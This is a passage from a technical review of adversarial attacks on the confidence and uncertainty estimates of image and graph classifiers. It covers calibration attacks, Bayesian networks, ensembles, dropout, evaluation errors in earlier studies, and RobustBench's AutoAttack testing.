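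Galil and El-Yaniv also report two measures that depend on the probabilities themselves. Lower values are better for both. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −ln p over all images, where p is the probability given to the true class. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between each class probability and the correct value, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. If a network gives an image's true class 0.7 and two other classes 0.2 and 0.1, the NLL for that image is 0.36 and the Brier score is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14.

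Under the white-box attack at 0.005, the NLL rose from 0.95–1.15 to 2.84–4.00, and the Brier score rose from 0.32–0.39 to 0.68–0.82. Of the five attacked networks, EfficientNetB0 has the best NLL but the worst Brier score.

ACE takes a single step, as FGSM does, so stronger versions probably exist. As with PostNet at large radii, a larger budget did not always make the attack more harmful. For VGG16, the black-box attack at 0.005 caused a higher selective risk than the attack at 0.05 at coverages above 60 per cent. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest taking several small steps to fix this. They also attacked SelectiveNet, a network with an extra output used to decide whether to answer, on CIFAR-10. With a VGG16 base, attacking this output, the obvious target, raised the error rate among accepted predictions from 0.67 to 7.72 per cent, while attacking the softmax confidence raised it to 8.29 per cent.

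Galil and El-Yaniv also tested an EfficientNetB0 trained on adversarial examples, and concluded that such training gives no significant protection. Their results at small budgets are more favourable. At a white-box budget of 0.0005, the AURC was 144.7 for this network and 291.5 for the ordinary one. At 0.005, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse (569.9 against 553.3), but both values are within 1 per cent of the worst possible for each network's accuracy, so we can't tell from them which network resists better. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), an attack on the entropy exposed weak calibration in an adversarially trained model that was nominally robust to standard attacks.

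### Four calibration attacks

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tested four attacks that keep the predicted label:

- The underconfidence attack minimises the gap between the two highest class probabilities.
- The overconfidence attack maximises the probability of the predicted class.
- The maximum miscalibration attack makes correct predictions underconfident and wrong ones overconfident.
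- The random confidence attack draws a target confidence for each input and pushes the model's confidence toward it.

Maximum miscalibration has the same aim as ACE and is the only one of the four attacks that requires the true label. With K classes, confidence cannot fall below 1/K. If a share q of the predictions is correct, a perfect attack would leave a gap of 1 − 1/K on the correct ones and a gap of 1 on the rest. The highest possible ECE is therefore q(1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) = 1 − q/K, or 0.99 for a model with 88 per cent accuracy on 100 classes.

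The black-box version builds on Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that improve the objective. This version needs the model's probabilities as well as its labels, so it assumes more access than black-box ACE does. The white-box version uses ten steps of PGD and discards part of each update to keep the label from flipping, with a dropout rate of 95 per cent for underconfidence attacks. Both use an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, about 13 levels out of 255. The main results come from 500 test images per dataset.

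Besides ECE, Obadinma and colleagues report the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) calibration error, which does not use bins. The evaluator sorts the predictions by confidence, keeps running totals of confidence and of correct predictions, and divides the largest gap between the two totals by the number of predictions. In the four-prediction example, the attack raises the KS error from 0.15 to 0.29 and the ECE from 0.30 to 0.48.

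The next table gives the ECE on CIFAR-100, with the KS error in brackets, for a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and two attention-based networks (ViT-Base and Swin-Large). Their accuracies are 88.1, 93.5 and 94.3 per cent, respectively.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | Swin-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 (0.035) | 0.064 (0.054) | 0.026 (0.010) |
| Underconfidence, black-box | 0.540 (0.479) | 0.572 (0.553) | 0.455 (0.430) |
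| Overconfidence, black-box | 0.124 (0.124) | 0.043 (0.043) | 0.039 (0.040) |
| Maximum miscalibration, black-box | 0.606 (0.497) | 0.616 (0.564) | 0.461 (0.434) |
| Random confidence, black-box | 0.558 (0.461) | 0.549 (0.505) | 0.433 (0.409) |
| Underconfidence, white-box | 0.213 (0.175) | 0.277 (0.274) | 0.191 (0.158) |
| Overconfidence, white-box | 0.072 (0.070) | 0.045 (0.017) | 0.038 (0.037) |
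| Maximum miscalibration, white-box | 0.187 (0.161) | 0.260 (0.262) | 0.135 (0.133) |
| Random confidence, white-box | 0.187 (0.156) | 0.236 (0.239) | 0.159 (0.136) |

The black-box attacks usually do more damage here, even though a white-box attacker knows more. On Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, however, the white-box underconfidence attack was slightly stronger than the black-box one. Athalye and colleagues list stronger black-box attacks as a warning sign of gradient masking, but Obadinma and colleagues attribute their results to the changes they made to PGD to keep the predicted label unchanged. The white-box maximum miscalibration attack also causes a lower ECE than the white-box underconfidence attack on all three models, so it falls short of the maximum. The white-box scores are therefore a poor measure of the most damage an attacker with full access could do.

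### Whether the order of models changes

ResNet-50 has a lower ECE than ViT-Base under the underconfidence attack, but nearly three times the ECE of ViT-Base under the overconfidence attack. The difference in accuracy explains much of this reversal. If every confidence is 1, the ECE equals the error rate, which is about 0.12 for ResNet-50 and 0.065 for ViT-Base. An overconfidence attack can therefore raise the ECE of an accurate model only a little, while an underconfidence attack can raise it more the more accurate the model is. Under the random confidence attack, ViT-Base has a slightly lower ECE than ResNet-50 but a higher KS error.

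Obadinma and colleagues ran these attacks on nine CIFAR-100 models, including smaller and larger versions of the same three architectures. The models' ECE rankings under underconfidence and overconfidence attacks have a Spearman correlation of only 0.47 for the black-box versions and −0.13 for the white-box versions. The rankings under black-box underconfidence and random confidence attacks nearly coincide (0.97). The ranking under overconfidence attacks is almost the same as the ranking by accuracy (0.96 black-box, 0.95 white-box), so an evaluator who used only overconfidence attacks would learn hardly anything beyond what clean accuracy already shows. However, nine models is a small sample, and some of the gaps between them are within the variation between training runs.

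The reversal between ResNet-50 and ViT-Base does not appear on the other two datasets, Caltech-101 and a German traffic-sign dataset. On both, ResNet-50's ECE is lower than or equal to ViT-Base's under all four black-box attacks.

An attack can lower the ECE, so a lower ECE after an attack does not prove that the confidence estimates withstood it. On Caltech-101, the black-box overconfidence attack lowered the ECE from 0.035 to 0.028 for ResNet-50 and from 0.137 to 0.081 for ViT-Base, because both models had been underconfident. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) notes the reverse case in language models, where lowering an overconfident model's confidence can appear to reduce its ECE.

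Lowering confidence also took fewer queries than raising it. For CIFAR-100 images on which ResNet-50 had a confidence of about 0.8, a drop of ten points took 6.5 queries on average and a rise of ten points took 9.8. For ViT-Base, the averages were 8.8 and 55.8. An attacker who can both lower and raise confidence controls the range between the two extremes, which later work calls the uncertainty span.

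Detectors of adversarial inputs were of limited help. On CIFAR-100, SpectralDefense, which analyses the frequencies in an image, separated ordinary Square Attack images from clean ones with an AUROC of 1.00, but reached only 0.71 for the underconfidence version and 0.52, almost chance, for the overconfidence version.

### What the defences achieved

Obadinma and colleagues tested the defences only against the black-box maximum miscalibration attack, so it is unknown whether their order would change under the other three. These are results on CIFAR-100, using ResNet-50 except in the last two rows:

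| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | KS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.606 | 0.497 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 | 0.530 |
| Splines | 87.6% | 0.020 | 0.681 | 0.573 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 | 0.279 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 | 0.440 |
| AAA | 88.0% | 0.038 | 0.225 | 0.123 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 | 0.145 |
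| RobustBench, ranked first | 69.0% | 0.137 | 0.248 | 0.200 |
| RobustBench, ranked third | 62.2% | 0.190 | 0.209 | 0.198 |

Splines, which fit a smooth curve to correct the confidence, gave the best calibration before the attack and the worst after it. This varies with the data, and on Caltech-101 with ViT-Base, splines had an ECE of 0.071 after the attack, close to the best result.

The same paper proposes training on calibration attacks as a defence, but this protected ResNet-50 less than ordinary adversarial training did. The result may be due more to the attacks used in training than to the idea itself, because the defence used the weak white-box version with a budget of 0.05, while the ordinary adversarial training used 0.1.

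The last two models come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of accuracy under attack. The attack barely changed the third-ranked model's ECE, but the model was already badly calibrated and misclassified more than a third of the images. It would rank first among the defences on the rise in ECE but last on ECE before the attack.

AAA slightly changes the model's output scores to misdirect query-based attacks. Its result therefore doesn't show how well the defence works against an attacker who has the model's weights or adapts the search to it.

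Compression scaling, the other defence proposed in the paper, had the lowest ECE after the attack in five of six combinations of dataset and architecture, not counting the RobustBench models. It maps all confidences into a narrow range near the top of the scale, on the assumption that an accurate model should usually be confident. This lowers the ECE but keeps the predictions in the same order. If a simplified version maps each confidence p in the four-prediction example to 0.8 + 0.2p, the correct predictions have confidences of 0.924, 0.922 and 0.920 after the attack, and the wrong one has 0.95. The ECE falls from 0.48 to 0.30, but the AUROC is still 0.

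ECE is a poor basis for ranking defences against these attacks. Ovadia and colleagues describe a model that scores well on ECE while ignoring its input. Similarly, a defence that gave every prediction a confidence of 0.88 would have an ECE near zero for ResNet-50 under all four attacks. An evaluator could detect such a defence by reporting AUROC or AURC alongside ECE.

### Stronger underconfidence attacks

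*The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the underconfidence objective, which closes the gap between the top two classes, does not make the model as unsure as possible. With four classes, probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 satisfy the objective, but confidence could fall to 0.25 if all four were equal. The 2024 results fit this criticism, since average confidence after the black-box underconfidence attack on CIFAR-100 was 0.465 for ResNet-50 and 0.404 for ViT-Base, far above the minimum of 0.01.

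Dang and colleagues studied graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as accounts in a payment system, partly by their connections. The attacker adds or removes connections instead of changing pixels. For example, a fraudster might link an account to trusted ones so that the model labels it legitimate with high confidence. Changing one connection can flip the label, so attacks with the 2024 objective often stopped early or failed outright.

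The new attack makes the probabilities more equal across all classes. It prioritises connections that are unlikely to flip the label, restores the label if it does flip, and tracks several candidate graphs instead of keeping only the best single change at each step. Dang and colleagues report that it raises ECE substantially while preserving accuracy, in tests with five calibration methods on four datasets. They also argue that more accurate models, and models trained on more classes, are more vulnerable. This is consistent with how ECE is calculated for underconfidence. If every confidence falls to 1/K, the ECE is q − 1/K, which grows with both the accuracy q and the number of classes K.

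The attack in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (Cheng, Modi and colleagues, 2025) also pushes the probabilities toward equality, but it works on images and adds a term that rewards the true label. A weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. The ideal result gives the true class a probability of (1 + λ/K)/(1 + λ), which is 0.25 for K = 10 classes and λ = 5. The true class then leads every other class by a margin of 1/(1 + λ). A larger λ lowers the confidence further but narrows this margin, so more labels flip. In one example, the attack reduced a network's confidence in a correctly recognised Samoyed dog from 40.1 to 2.3 per cent. The preprint doesn't show whether the attack is stronger than the 2024 underconfidence attack, because its tables for that comparison contain no numbers.

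## Bayesian networks, ensembles and dropout

Bayesian neural networks, deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout make several predictions for each input and use disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. In 2017 this looked like a way to detect adversarial attacks, since a perturbation that misleads one network might not mislead its variants in the same way. A re-examination in 2024 found that stronger attacks defeat such detectors, and that several evaluations had been favourable because of programming errors.

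### Three ways to get several predictions

An ordinary network has one fixed value for each weight. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over weights, the posterior, which favours weights that fit both the training data and some prior assumptions. To classify an input, the program draws S sets of weights from the posterior, runs the input through the S resulting networks and averages their class probabilities:

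p(y | x) ≈ (1/S) · Σₛ p(y | x, θₛ)

The exact posterior over a neural network's weights is too hard to compute, so every practical method approximates it. Variational methods fit a simpler distribution, such as an independent Gaussian for each weight.

Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout average their predictions in the same way. An ensemble's members start training from different random weights, while dropout reuses a single trained network with random units switched off. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) notes that dropout adds no parameters and doesn't change the training procedure.

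Suppose two sampled networks give an image the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.693, while the networks' individual entropies average 0.325. The difference of 0.368 is the mutual information, which comes from the networks' disagreement. If both networks had output (0.5, 0.5), the total entropy would be the same but the mutual information would be zero. An overconfidence attack on the total entropy therefore has to make the networks confident and make them agree.

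### Rising uncertainty under a weak attack

Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, trained four kinds of Bayesian network on MNIST digits, one of them with dropout. They attacked the average prediction of 100 sampled networks with FGSM. Accuracy dropped quickly, but predictive entropy, mutual information and the share of sampled networks that disagreed with the majority all rose with the size of the perturbation, much as they did under random noise. FGSM images made on a separate, ordinary network had the same effect. Rawat and colleagues concluded that Bayesian networks could serve as detectors of adversarial examples.

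The study's evidence was thin because it covered one easy dataset, measured no false-alarm rates, and used only single-step attacks on the label. Some attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to turn any digit into a uniform grey square. Tests with FGSM, a single-step attack, can also be misleading. Kopetzki and colleagues found that PostNet detected FGSM almost perfectly on one dataset but did worse than guessing against PGD.

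### How to attack an averaged prediction

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, tested Bayesian networks again with stronger attacks. They approximated the posterior in four ways:

- **Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC)** draws weights by simulating a walk through the space of possible weights. Its samples approach the true posterior as the walk gets longer, so researchers treat it as the gold standard, but in practice it only works for networks with up to a few hundred thousand weights.
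- **Parameter-space variational inference (PSVI)** fits an independent bell curve to each weight. Rawat and colleagues had tested it under the name Bayes by Backprop.
- **Function-space variational inference (FSVI)** fits a distribution over the functions that the network computes, instead of treating the weights as the target.
- **Monte Carlo dropout** is the cheapest approximation of the four.

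The datasets were MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.3, 0.1 and 8/255 respectively. The attacker had full access to the model and could draw samples from its posterior.

An attack on such a model has to combine the sampled networks somehow. Let pₛ be the probability that network s gives the true class. One option is to raise the average of the separate losses, −log pₛ. Feng and colleagues instead raised the loss of the average prediction, −log[(1/S) Σₛ pₛ], because the average is what the model reports. The gradient of this loss, which Rawat and colleagues had already derived, is a weighted average of the separate gradients:

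∇L = Σₛ pₛ ∇Lₛ / Σₛ pₛ

The weights change how much each network contributes to the attack. Suppose network A gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and network B gives it 0.1. The gradient of −log p with respect to a network's own score for the true class has size 1 − p, which is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. Under the plain average, B therefore contributes nine times as much as A, although B is already wrong. With weights of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, each contributes 0.09, so the attack is directed equally at A, which still supports the right answer.

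Feng and colleagues sampled ten networks at each attack step and evaluated the result on 100 networks. Besides FGSM and 40 steps of PGD, they ran a two-stage attack called PGD+. Its first 40 steps change the predicted label, and another 40 lower the uncertainty while keeping the image within the allowed distance of the original. PGD+ doesn't need the true label, unlike Galil and El-Yaniv's ACE attack.

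### Three tasks, three failures

The first task was ordinary classification. Under PGD on MNIST, small convolutional networks trained with the four Bayesian methods classified 0.5 to 0.6 per cent of images correctly, and an ordinary network classified 1.1 per cent correctly. On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian methods reached 4.2 to 5.3 per cent and the ordinary network 4.7 per cent. Testing only with FGSM would have suggested that FSVI was more robust, since its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under that attack was 43.9 per cent, compared with 24.0 per cent for the ordinary network. At smaller perturbation budgets, accuracy varied considerably with random seeds and training settings, but the Bayesian networks had no marked advantage there either.

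In the second task, half of the images were clean and half attacked, and the model had to reject the attacked ones using the entropy of its predictions. The third task replaced the attacked half with unfamiliar images, such as clothes for a model trained on digits, and the attacker altered only these, to lower their uncertainty. Both tasks measured average selective accuracy. The evaluator rejects the most uncertain 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99 per cent of inputs, measures the accuracy on the rest each time, and averages the results.

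These are the scores on MNIST with the small convolutional network:

| Method | Attacked images, FGSM | Attacked images, PGD | Attacked images, PGD+ | Unfamiliar images, no attack | Unfamiliar images, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 | 83.9 | 47.2 |
| Dropout | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 | 83.9 | 20.0 |
| PSVI | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 | 83.9 | 18.0 |
| FSVI | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 | 84.1 | 15.5 |

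If the model gets every clean image right and every other image wrong, random rejection scores 50. Once a perfect detector has rejected a share r of the inputs, the model's accuracy on the rest is 0.5/(1 − r), until it reaches 1. Averaging over r gives a best possible score of 0.5 + 0.5 ln 2, or 84.7 per cent, and a worst of 0.5 − 0.5 ln 2, or 15.3 per cent. Feng and colleagues put these limits at 87.5 and 12.5 because they assume that accuracy changes linearly as the evaluator rejects more inputs. On CIFAR-10, dropout, PSVI and FSVI all scored 15.2 to 15.3 on attacked unfamiliar images, so they rejected nearly all the familiar images first. The attacks were therefore even more successful than the paper's limits suggest.

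The ranking of the methods depends on the attack. FSVI is first under FGSM and last under PGD+. Much of its lead under FGSM comes from accuracy. It still classified 41.9 per cent of the attacked digits correctly, so rejecting inputs at random would have scored about 71. Relative to random rejection, FSVI is also the weakest of the four methods under FGSM, and dropout is the strongest.

PGD, which targets only the label, already pushes most of the detectors below chance. This contradicts the idea behind the 2017 claim, that a model should be unsure about adversarial images it misclassifies. HMC still scores 60.2 on MNIST even under PGD+, clearly above chance, although Feng and colleagues write that all methods fail. On FashionMNIST it scores 41.3, below chance but well ahead of the others. HMC may be somewhat more robust, or ten samples per step may be too few to attack it effectively. Feng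 and colleagues saw no need to use more, so these scores are upper limits. The scores also don't show how HMC would behave in larger networks.

### Errors in the earlier evaluations

Feng and colleagues also examined the published code behind earlier claims of robustness and found the same error in all of it. A Bayesian network applies softmax to each sampled network's scores and then averages the probabilities, but standard attack software is designed for raw scores and applies softmax again. This flattens the probabilities and weakens the gradient that the attack relies on. With ten classes, a probability of 1 becomes 0.23 in the attack's loss.

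The other errors differed from study to study:

- **Smith and Gal (2018)** reported that the epistemic uncertainty of a dropout network helped to detect attacks on photographs of cats and dogs. Their code left batch normalisation in training mode. This operation rescales values using the other images in the same batch, and because clean, noisy and attacked images went through separately, the detector could exploit differences between the batches. The code also cut the pixel values of the noisy images to between 0 and 1, although the scale ran to 255. That erased most of the content and gave these images very low uncertainty. After the corrections, detection was no better than chance, and epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total entropy.
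- **Carbone and colleagues (2020) and Bortolussi and colleagues (2022)** averaged the gradients of the sampled networks instead of attacking the average prediction. Their networks also produced such large scores before softmax that many gradients came out as exactly zero, which is gradient masking by accident. For HMC on MNIST, the reported accuracy under PGD was 97.0 per cent. After Feng and colleagues rescaled the scores and corrected the loss, it was 2.2 per cent. For PSVI it fell from 93.8 to 0.1 per cent.
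- **Zhang and colleagues (2021)** proposed an extra training term to make Bayesian networks more robust. Their attack took its gradient from a single randomly drawn network, and its step size was many thousands of times the budget, so each step threw the pixels to the edge of what the budget allowed. At a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, the corrected PGD attack lowered accuracy from 3.6 to 0.04 per cent, and the corrected FGSM attack lowered it from 25.3 to 8.6.

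In a fourth study, Wicker and colleagues (2021) trained Bayesian networks for certified robustness, but the study contained both the double-softmax and averaged-gradient errors. Feng and colleagues estimate that without these errors, its accuracy for HMC on FashionMNIST would have been about 6 per cent instead of 40 per cent.

These corrections do not refute Carbone and colleagues' theory that the gradients of a Bayesian network vanish on the data in the limit of infinite data. Feng and colleagues accept the analysis but doubt that it explains results from networks of finite size. The claim that Bayesian networks are inherently robust has gained little new support since. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) say the question is still debated, but the studies they cite in favour of inherent robustness date from 2020 and 2021. *A unified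 Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* states that Bayesian methods do not guarantee robustness and proposes training them against a random distribution of attacks.

### Ensembles last, dropout first

Feng and colleagues did not test ensembles. Ledda and colleagues did in 2023, in the paper whose threat model for uncertainty attacks the opening section described. They ran only overconfidence attacks, on ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, either as ensembles of five or with dropout. Some dropout networks were trained with dropout, at rates of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, and others had it added after training. They measured uncertainty as the variance between predictions or the entropy of the average prediction, and used attack budgets from 1/255 to 8/255.

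The paper compares three attack objectives. The minimum variance attack makes the sampled predictions agree. The auto-target attack pushes their average toward the most likely wrong class. The stabilising attack pushes the average toward the most likely class, right or wrong. It was usually the most effective because it lowers both variance and entropy.

Ensembles and networks trained with dropout started with similar uncertainty. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the attacks reduced the variance to about 10⁻⁶ for ensembles and 10⁻⁴ for dropout. A second test mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 attacked images from CIFAR-100. As the budget grew, the methods began to reject the familiar CIFAR-10 images before the attacked ones, and networks trained with dropout resisted this best. Ledda and colleagues concluded that ensembles were the least robust method and dropout generally the most robust.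 They suggested that larger ensembles might do better but would require more computation.

The gap is smaller in practice than a factor of 100 suggests. A variance of 10⁻⁴ corresponds to differences of roughly 0.01 between predicted probabilities, and 10⁻⁶ to roughly 0.001, so a user would probably consider both models certain.

The same paper tested DUQ, which measures uncertainty in a single pass as the distance to the nearest class centre. Small perturbations quickly spoiled its estimates on unfamiliar images, but larger ones did not ruin them completely. Ledda and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar images may be hard to move close to a centre, but the attack settings could also explain the incomplete failure. The attack on DUQ took 10 steps of 0.001, so unless it started from a random point, it could change a pixel by at most 0.01 (about 2.6/255), even when the budget was 8/255. The attacks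 on ensembles and dropout took 150 steps of 0.002, more than enough to use that whole budget.

### Whether random gradients explain dropout's lead

Dropout's lead over ensembles could also come from the attack. An ensemble of five always consists of the same five networks, so the attacker can compute its gradient exactly, and the evaluator measures uncertainty on those same networks. With dropout, the attacker averaged 30 random passes per step and the evaluator used 100 passes for the final measurement, so a perturbation has to work on versions of the network that the attacker never sampled.

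Sampling noise alone can't have stopped the attack. Averaging 30 passes reduces the noise to about 18 per cent of its single-pass level, and the attacker ran 4,500 passes over 150 steps. But PGD uses only the sign of each gradient, so noise can still reverse the step for pixels where the true gradient is weak. When the predictions nearly agree, this might be enough to keep the variance at 10⁻⁴ instead of letting it fall to 10⁻⁶.

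Feng and colleagues found direct evidence that dropout can hinder an attack. When they ran 40 steps of PGD on the dropout network of Smith and Gal, the gradients shrank during the attack. They then attacked the network with dropout off, and used the result as the starting point for a second attack on its uncertainty with dropout on. This lowered accuracy to 2 per cent and defeated the detector. In their own comparison on CIFAR-10, dropout did no better than PSVI or FSVI, but those methods also draw random weights, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of randomness.

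Ledda and colleagues report no check of this kind. Repeating the attack with several hundred passes per step, or starting it with dropout switched off, would show how much of the gap remains. If dropout's variance then fell to the ensemble's level, its lead would have been due to gradient masking. Until someone runs that test, it is unclear how much of the difference between the two methods comes from the attack rather than the models.

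*Success of Uncertainty-Aware Deep Models Depends on Data Manifold Geometry* (Penrod, Termotto and colleagues, 2022) compares six methods, including HMC, ensembles, dropout and DUQ, on MNIST and on simple two-dimensional data. No method was best at everything, but ensembles tended to be robust where the data occupied only a small part of the input space, as images do. The ensemble members then learn different class boundaries, so a perturbation that crosses one may not cross the others.

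This is consistent with the 2023 result because the attackers had different knowledge and aims. Penrod and colleagues tried to change the predicted label using perturbations made on a separate substitute network, so the attacker could not see where each member's boundary lay. Ledda and colleagues gave the attacker access to all five networks and targeted the uncertainty estimate. Diversity among the members helps against the first attacker, but the second can account for every member.

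### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Without an attacker, ensembles again look better than dropout. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, lists correlated sub-networks and too little uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs among dropout's weaknesses, and notes that variational Bayesian networks do worse than ensembles when the data shift. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) compared dropout with two Bayesian reference models in controlled experiments and found dropout's estimates unreliable. A model can therefore rank low on ordinary data and high under an overconfidence attack, but the attack is unlikely to add information that the model's uncertainty estimates already lacked.

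Arce and colleagues extended the attacks on Bayesian networks to both directions. Their attacker chooses a target, such as equal probabilities for all ten digits, and minimises the squared distance between the model's average prediction μ and the target G:

J = ‖μ − G‖²,  ∇J = 2(μ − G)ᵀ∇μ

Both μ and its gradient are averages over the posterior, so the attacker has to estimate them from samples. The attack draws a separate set of samples for each, because using the same set for both would bias the estimate of their product. The attack does not need true labels.

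Arce and colleagues tested the attack on a variational network trained on MNIST, using images of letters as the unfamiliar inputs. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, or 0.018 per pixel if spread evenly, raised the model's entropy on the digits so much that it became nearly useless for recognising unfamiliar images. Lowering the entropy on the letters was harder, but at the same budget it also removed most of the difference between digits and letters. Obadinma and colleagues had found a similar asymmetry in ordinary networks, where lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it. Arce and colleagues' network had only two hidden layers of ten units each, so the result may not carry over to larger models.

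The 2017 claim reappears in *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025), which reports that dropout uncertainty in a classifier of facial attributes rises sharply under FGSM, PGD and a related attack, and recommends using it to flag suspicious inputs. Those standard attacks target only the predicted label, so the result does not show that dropout uncertainty would flag inputs from an attacker who also lowers it, as PGD+ does. Adversarial training is the more established defence. Ledda and colleagues left it for later work, which became a leaderboard of adversarially trained networks under uncertainty attacks.

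## A leaderboard of uncertainty built from RobustBench models

In 2024, Ledda and colleagues ranked 23 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench by how far an attacker could move their predictive entropy. Their ranking differs considerably from RobustBench's. On CIFAR-10, the top network probably ranks first because of gradient masking, and the second-place network is only 13th of 15 in accuracy under attack.

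### How RobustBench tests accuracy

RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under label attacks. On its main leaderboards, the attacker knows the whole network and may change each colour value by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or 4/255 on ImageNet. A leaderboard cannot rely on adaptive attacks, which nobody can automate. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, therefore restrict entry to models that a fixed attack suite should be able to test. An entry has to meet three conditions:

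- Its gradients are generally not zero. A network that first rounds its inputs to a few coarse levels would fail this condition, because a gradient attack would have nothing to follow.
- It always gives the same output for the same input.
- It does not run an optimisation loop while classifying an input, since computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or expensive.

RobustBench's ban on random outputs excludes dropout networks and Bayesian networks that draw new weights for each prediction. A leaderboard built from its models therefore provides little evidence about uncertainty estimates based on disagreement between sampled predictions. Ledda and colleagues measured uncertainty only by the entropy of the softmax probabilities.

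RobustBench tests each entry with AutoAttack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, assembled it from four label attacks and fixed all their settings in advance:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress several times during 100 steps. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the classification loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far.
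- Targeted APGD-DLR searches in the same way but with a different loss, and tries nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack, the random search that Obadinma and colleagues adapted for their calibration attacks, makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

The loss in APGD-DLR, the difference of logits ratio, addresses a common cause of gradient masking. In its basic form it is

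DLR = −(score of the true class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For the cat photograph with scores 2, 1 and 0, the DLR loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. Multiplying all three scores by 100 doesn't change this loss, but it brings the softmax probability of cat so close to 1 that the gradient of the usual classification loss practically vanishes. One network that Croce and Hein tested correctly classified 93.5 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images, 89.5 per cent under APGD-CE and none under targeted APGD-DLR.

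AutoAttack runs the four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the network still classifies correctly. An image counts against the network if any attack succeeds on it, so the final accuracy reflects the worst case for each image. AutoAttack returns an image unchanged if all four attacks fail on it or if the network misclassified it from the start. For a network with 93 per cent accuracy on clean images and 71 per cent under attack, 78 per cent of the returned images are therefore unaltered, and uncertainty measured on them is the uncertainty on clean data.

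Croce and Hein (2020) used AutoAttack to test 49 deterministic models from published papers. All but one had lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points. For models with random components, Croce and Hein provide a separate version that averages each gradient over 20 computations, but RobustBench does not admit such models.

### A score that fell from 18.50 to 7.40 per cent

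A model can meet all three entry conditions and still receive too high a score. Xiao and colleagues (2020) reported 52.4 per cent accuracy under attack for a CIFAR-10 network built with a method called k-Winners-Take-All. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50 per cent, but its components gave very different results:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.28% |
| APGD-CE | 39.99% |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 32.34% |
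| FAB | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% |
| All four, worst case per image | 18.50% |
| Square Attack with 30 restarts | 7.40% |

FAB found no successful perturbation for any image. Square Attack lowered accuracy the most, even though it uses less information than the other three attacks, which is a sign of gradient masking. Because Square Attack searches at random, one run can miss perturbations that another would find. When Croce and colleagues restarted it 30 times, accuracy fell to 7.40 per cent.

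According to the RobustBench site, evaluators can estimate robustness accurately without adaptive attacks if they restrict which models may enter. In this case, the standard estimate was two and a half times too high. Croce and colleagues responded by adding a warning flag to AutoAttack that appears when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the gradient-based attacks. When they introduced the flag, the network of Xiao and colleagues was the only entry that triggered it.

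RobustBench also lists the lowest accuracy found by any known evaluation. This usually differs little from the AutoAttack result. For Rebuffi2021Fixing, the CIFAR-10 leader in 2021, AutoAttack gave 66.58 per cent, and a combination of AutoAttack with another attack gave 66.56 per cent. The column matters more for models whose robustness AutoAttack overestimates, because an outside evaluator can correct their scores without changing the standard test for other models.

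Croce and colleagues also evaluated uncertainty, but only on unattacked images. The models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 had an average ECE of 21 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for an ordinary network. Most were underconfident. Temperature scaling, which divides all scores by a fitted number, closed much but not all of the gap. Many of these models were also worse than the ordinary network at detecting unfamiliar images.

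### The uncertainty span

Instead of running several separate attacks, as Obadinma and colleagues did, Ledda and colleagues propose measuring the range within which an attacker can move the estimate, on the grounds that every uncertainty attack aims at some point in this range. They call it the uncertainty span. For an image x, it is the highest entropy the attacker can reach within the budget minus the lowest:

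span(x) = max H(x + δ) − min H(x + δ)

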